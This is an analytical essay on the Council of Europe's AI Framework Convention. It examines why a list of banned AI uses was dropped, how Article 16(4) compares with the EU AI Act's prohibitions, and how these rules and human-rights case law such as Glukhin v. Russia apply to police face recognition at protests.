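EU governments gave the Commission its mandate in November 2022. Their stated reason was defensive. The treaty might affect common EU rules, so the Union had to negotiate "in order to protect the integrity of Union law". Neither that wording nor the Commission's earlier proposed instructions addressed bans. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), on signing the treaty, does not include prohibitions in its list of what the EU had pursued in the talks. The listed aims were compatibility with EU law, consistency with the AI Act, a treaty of good quality that added something, and international reach.

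A mandate like this gave the Commission a motive to resist Article 14. The AI Act was unfinished, and its rules on police face recognition were among the most disputed, so a treaty with a flat ban could have committed the EU to something its own legislators had not agreed to. But there is no record of the Commission asking for the list to be removed.

By the time of ratification, the EU institutions treated the question as settled. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), on concluding the treaty, describes Article 16(4) in one sentence, notes that the AI Act already contains relevant prohibitions, and proposes to carry out the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.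 In a consent vote, Parliament can accept or reject a treaty but cannot amend it, so the result does not show how many members would have preferred a list of bans.

### Did the looser text bring in more states?

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's public record of the Council of Europe treaty showed that 20 states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it.

| Group | Signed | Not signed | Ratified |
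|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, for its 27 members | The EU, September 2024 | – | The EU, 15 May 2026 |
| The other 19 Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye | None |
| The 11 non-members that took part in the drafting | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru | None |

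The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Its 27 members could have supplied them, but the Commission argued that the EU had exclusive power to conclude the treaty, and none of them has signed separately. At least three of the other 19 Council of Europe members therefore have to ratify. Even then, the treaty takes effect only after a further three months, so it was still not in force in December 2026.

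The United States signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. The Trump administration has since rescinded the AI executive order that had shaped the US negotiating position, and Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely. Until a signatory ratifies, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to assess the need for a ban or meet the Convention's other requirements.

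It is too early to call the membership strategy a failure on that basis. The Budapest Convention took more than two and a half years to enter into force, and the United States ratified it almost five years after signing. The five signatures from outside Europe also have some value, including one from Japan, which had objected to the bans in 2022. But although the negotiators' concessions have gained signatures, no state outside the EU has yet made a binding commitment.

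It is also unclear which concession won those signatures. The threat not to sign concerned private companies, and the negotiators responded by letting each party choose how to address them. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". Dropping the list of bans may have helped to bring Japan in, but there is no documented sign that it made a difference to the other four non-European signatories.

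### Reservations and an optional protocol

Even if a list would have put some states off, the negotiators could have kept it and let those states opt out. Bertuzzi notes that treaties normally handle such disagreements by letting a state join with a reservation to the part it cannot accept. The zero draft ruled out reservations, and the adopted text permits only a narrow one for federal states. But the negotiators could have allowed a reservation to Article 14 alone. Japan could then have joined without the bans, and the states willing to accept them would have been bound.

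An optional protocol would have had a similar effect, as with the Council of Europe's protocol against human cloning. The Budapest Convention is a closer parallel. Its drafters could not agree to criminalise racist propaganda because some delegations were worried about freedom of expression, so they left it out, and a separate protocol has covered it since 2003. The United States joined the convention but not the protocol.

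Reservations would have put more pressure on governments than a protocol, because a government can stay out of a protocol by doing nothing, whereas to escape the ban through a reservation it would have had to announce that it wanted to keep using a practice the treaty outlawed. Bertuzzi makes the same point about companies, arguing that the American opt-in proposal would have spared the US government the embarrassment of openly exempting them.

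Neither device would have helped people in the countries whose governments most wanted to keep their cameras, because those governments would have opted out. Too many reservations might also have made the ban look like a minority view. Still, both devices show that the negotiators did not have to choose between red lines and a wide membership. A protocol is still possible, and the Conference of the Parties would be a natural place to propose one, but it cannot meet until the Convention is in force.

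## What a treaty ban would have changed in law

A ban in the treaty would have mattered most to people whom other laws don't protect. Inside the EU, the AI Act already restricts live face recognition by the police. In all 46 Council of Europe states, the European Convention on Human Rights limits surveillance, and people can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. Whether the lack of a list of banned uses left a real gap depends on what the AI Act and the European Convention on Human Rights cover, and on how much protection the treaty's Article 16(4) gives where they don't apply.

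### What Article 16(4) obliges

The Explanatory Report confirms that the duty in Article 16(4) applies only if a party itself judges a use of AI incompatible with human rights, and that the party then chooses whether to respond with a ban, a moratorium or something milder. It advises states to consider a ban only where they find the risk unacceptable, to check whether other measures could reduce that risk, and to set up reviews so that a ban can end. These conditions closely resemble those in Article 13 of the zero draft. The negotiators dropped the duty to have a power to ban but kept the conditions on using it as non-binding guidance.

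Other parties would find it hard to tell whether a government had made the assessment. Under Article 24, each party reports to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies. The article does not mention bans, so a government could leave face recognition out of its report. However, the Conference chooses the format and could include a question about Article 16(4). It can also recommend how to interpret "incompatible". The recommendation would not be binding, but according to the Explanatory Report, parties are expected to take it into account in good faith. The treaty requires each party to have independent oversight with adequate powers, but it sets up no court, and states must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

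Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, reads the clause in much the same way. She finds that it creates a procedural duty to assess but no obligation to ban anything. She also criticises the drafting of Article 16, which refers to "risks", "adverse impacts" and uses of AI that are "incompatible" with human rights without explaining how the three relate.

Stoyanova does not dismiss the treaty as a whole. She argues that its general wording need not mean weaker duties than the EU AI Act's, because the Act's more precise categories have exceptions. A system that helps officials examine asylum claims, for instance, can escape the Act's "high-risk" rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task. This is a fair point about high-risk systems, but it has little bearing on bans. She expressly excludes the Act's prohibited practices from her comparison and notes that they allow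 no general derogations.

Article 4 is a better reason to think the treaty has some force. It requires each party to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations. A government that believes a use of AI violates those obligations must therefore already address it, whatever it decides under Article 16(4). How much this restricts the police depends on the human rights law that binds the state, and Stoyanova doubts that this law is yet specific enough about AI.

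She also notes two deletions that received much less notice than the list of bans. Article 6(2) of the zero draft would have required a legal basis, and prior consideration of necessity and proportionality, for any use of AI in the public sector. The revised draft of January 2023 narrowed this to systems that substantially inform official decisions, and the July 2023 draft removed it. Article 18 would have created national supervisory authorities whose procedures could end in a ban on a system. The January revision removed the possibility of a ban. For a country outside the Strasbourg system, a binding rule that the police need a legal basis before they use biometric surveillance might have been worth nearly as much as a ban, and states would probably have found it easier to accept.

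### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU amended its list of prohibited practices in 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of Article 5, which prohibits:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way;
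- generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent;
- generating child sexual abuse material;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage;
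- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometrics to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- "real-time" remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions.

The new bans, on intimate images and child abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation. The EU added them only two years after it adopted the AI Act, so a list of bans can be updated. A treaty is harder to update because, under Article 28 of the Convention, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

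The Act bans police from using live face recognition to identify people in public, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a person suspected of a serious offence listed in an annex to the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison under national law.

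Even then, police need a national law that permits such use, and each country may permit less than the Act does or nothing at all. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need prior authorisation from a judge or from an independent authority whose decisions are binding. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop at once and delete everything. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. But the cameras still scan everyone who walks past, which was the European Data Protection Supervisor's main objection to the technology.

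The rules for searching recorded footage are much lighter. Article 5 does not prohibit such searches, but Article 26(10) requires police who search footage for a suspect to obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a potential suspect. It also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. These requirements are part of the rules for high-risk systems, which the 2026 amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 for biometric identification. Public authorities with systems already in service by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. Until those dates, the limits on searching footage come mainly from data protection and human rights law.

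The line between live and later searches is therefore important but unclear. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays", to stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long a short delay is.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Convention's exemption is broader because it covers activities "related to" protecting national security. A camera network that serves both the police and the intelligence service would remain under the AI Act, but a government might try to exempt at least part of its use from the Convention.

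### Glukhin v. Russia

The leading human rights judgment on the subject concerns Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard cutout of a political activist whose prosecution had caused a public outcry. Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia* recounts that police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of this on a public Telegram channel. According to Glukhin, they used face recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected footage from the stations he had passed through, and several days later used live face recognition to locate and arrest him. A Russian court convicted him of failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

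Glukhin could not easily prove how the police had found him. *European Court of Human Rights: Groundbreaking ruling on facial recognition* reports that the Strasbourg court accepted his account because nothing else explained how quickly the police had identified him. The Russian government had not denied using the technology, and there were many reports of similar cases. The ruling partly answers the worry that people cannot challenge surveillance they never notice. But Glukhin knew that something had happened because the police arrested him, while the thousands of other passengers whose faces the cameras scanned had no arrest to alert them.

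In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found violations of the right to private life and of freedom of expression. It held that using face recognition against Glukhin met no "pressing social need". His offence was minor, and nobody accused him of violence or of disrupting traffic. The court also held that states using face recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and that the need for safeguards is even greater when the technology is used live.

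The Court did not rule out face recognition as such in *Glukhin v. Russia*. Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as holding that blanket police use to identify protesters violates fundamental rights unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. In one passage, the Court went further and called the use of such intrusive technology against someone exercising freedom of expression "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". Read broadly, this means that no regulation could make it lawful to use face recognition to identify people for protesting peacefully. But the passage is about Glukhin's circumstances, and a government with better laws than Russia's would argue that it does not apply.

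In *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez call this the Court's first judgment on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights. Stoyanova's 2025 survey of the case law cites no later judgment on the technology. So the Court has not yet decided whether police may scan a crowd for a dangerous suspect under a detailed law and with a judge's approval, which is the use that governments mostly defend.

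### Police scan a protest

Suppose police park a van with live face recognition cameras beside a peaceful demonstration. They might want to record who is there, or they might be looking for one man wanted for murder, whom they have good reason to expect in the crowd. Most of the texts treat these two operations differently, even though both use the same equipment to scan the same faces.

| Rule | Identifying everyone present | Looking for one murder suspect |
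|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, Article 14, if the biometric item covers all identification | Banned | Banned |
| Zero draft, Article 14, if the item covers only emotions | Not banned by that item; perhaps by the catch-all item | Probably lawful |
| December 2023 text | Lawful unless the state uses its mechanism for bans | Same |
| Article 16(4) | Lawful unless the state itself finds the use incompatible and then bans it | Same |
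| EU AI Act | Banned | Lawful with a national law and prior authorisation |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Very likely a violation | Depends on the law and the safeguards |

Of the rules in the table, only the wide reading of the zero draft would protect the crowd in both cases, but it would also stop the police from using biometric surveillance to look for the murderer. On the narrow reading, a protester would have to rely on the ban on uses that pursue no legitimate aim and are not necessary in a democratic society. A government would answer that it wanted to prevent disorder, and the argument would then be much the same as under ordinary human rights law.

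The December 2023 text and Article 16(4) of the adopted treaty give the same result on the day of the protest but differ afterwards. Under the earlier wording, campaigners could have complained that their country had no procedure for banning such a use, and an outsider could have checked the claim. Under Article 16(4), the government can reply that it does not consider the use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners would do better to rely on the treaty's other provisions, such as the requirement in Article 16 to address adverse impacts on human rights or the right to complain in Article 14. If the police acted to protect national security, even these provisions might not apply.

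The AI Act comes closest to separating the two operations in advance. The European Convention on Human Rights would probably separate them too, but usually after the event. Glukhin waited almost four years after his arrest for a judgment. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration next Saturday needs to know beforehand whether the police may identify those who attend, and a fixed rule makes that much clearer.

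### Whom a ban would have reached

Britain is the clearest case where a ban would have changed police practice. The AI Act does not apply to British police, who openly use live face recognition without a dedicated statute, and do so on a large scale in London.

An English court has considered a case very similar to the protest example. In 2018 South Wales Police used live face recognition outside an arms fair in Cardiff where Ed Bridges was protesting peacefully. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. But it did not accept that the use was disproportionate. The force could therefore correct its policies and start again, and it did. Under a treaty ban that covered identification, correcting the policies would not have made the use lawful.

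Bridges could not have sued under the treaty itself, since British courts do not enforce treaties that Parliament has not written into domestic law. But a ban might have helped him indirectly through the European Convention on Human Rights, which individuals can enforce. Stoyanova notes that the Strasbourg court regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret that Convention, and has sometimes relied on treaties that the state before it had not ratified. A clear prohibition accepted by many European states would have been strong evidence that scanning crowds is not "necessary in a democratic society". The adopted text provides no such evidence, and a government's lawyers could point out that states considered a ban and left it out.

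The legal gap is wider in the United States, where the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction and the rules on police face recognition come mostly from states and cities. In New Orleans, a private non-profit ran a camera network that sent police officers live alerts when it recognised a wanted person. The police paused the alerts in 2025 amid doubts about whether they complied with a city ordinance. The zero draft's ban would have applied to the police, but its application to the non-profit would have been open to dispute because the biometric item covered only public authorities. The ban would have bound the United States only if it had ratified the treaty, and it has not ratified even the version without a ban.

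A treaty ban would not have applied to Moscow's use of live face recognition. The city had equipped more than 3,000 cameras with the technology by September 2017, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in Glukhin v. Russia, and it extended the system to the underground in 2018. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, before negotiations on the AI treaty began. Russia could now join only by invitation, with the consent of every party.

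Inside the EU, a ban as wide as the zero draft's would have gone further than the AI Act by removing the exceptions for finding murder suspects and missing children. A ban no stricter than the Act would have added little there, although Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU police cooperation that exempt Denmark from the Act's rule on live identification and Ireland from part of it.

Hungary is a harder test of EU law. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the authorities to prohibit assemblies that conflict with the country's "child protection" law, a measure aimed at Pride marches. The new law also made attending a prohibited march a petty offence and extended police face recognition to petty offences generally. The Budapest march went ahead that June despite a police ban. The police later announced that they would not fine the participants, but by then the law had already given people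 a reason to stay at home.

If such a system is "real-time", the AI Act forbids this use, because a petty offence is far below the four-year threshold. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for comparison. The government could describe this as a later search, which Article 5 does not prohibit and to which the Act's authorisation rules do not yet apply. Campaigners have argued that a fast enough comparison is still "real-time", because the definition includes "limited short delays". Both readings are arguable, and the answer may depend on how quickly the institute works.

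Glukhin's case is very close to this one, because he too had committed only a minor offence connected with a demonstration, and the police first identified him from still images. A Hungarian protester would have a strong claim in Strasbourg, though the court would probably not decide it quickly. On its wide reading, the zero draft's ban covered identification from a photograph as well as from a live camera, so it would have made the dispute about timing irrelevant. The ban would have bound Hungary through the EU's ratification, and the European Commission could have taken Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking it.
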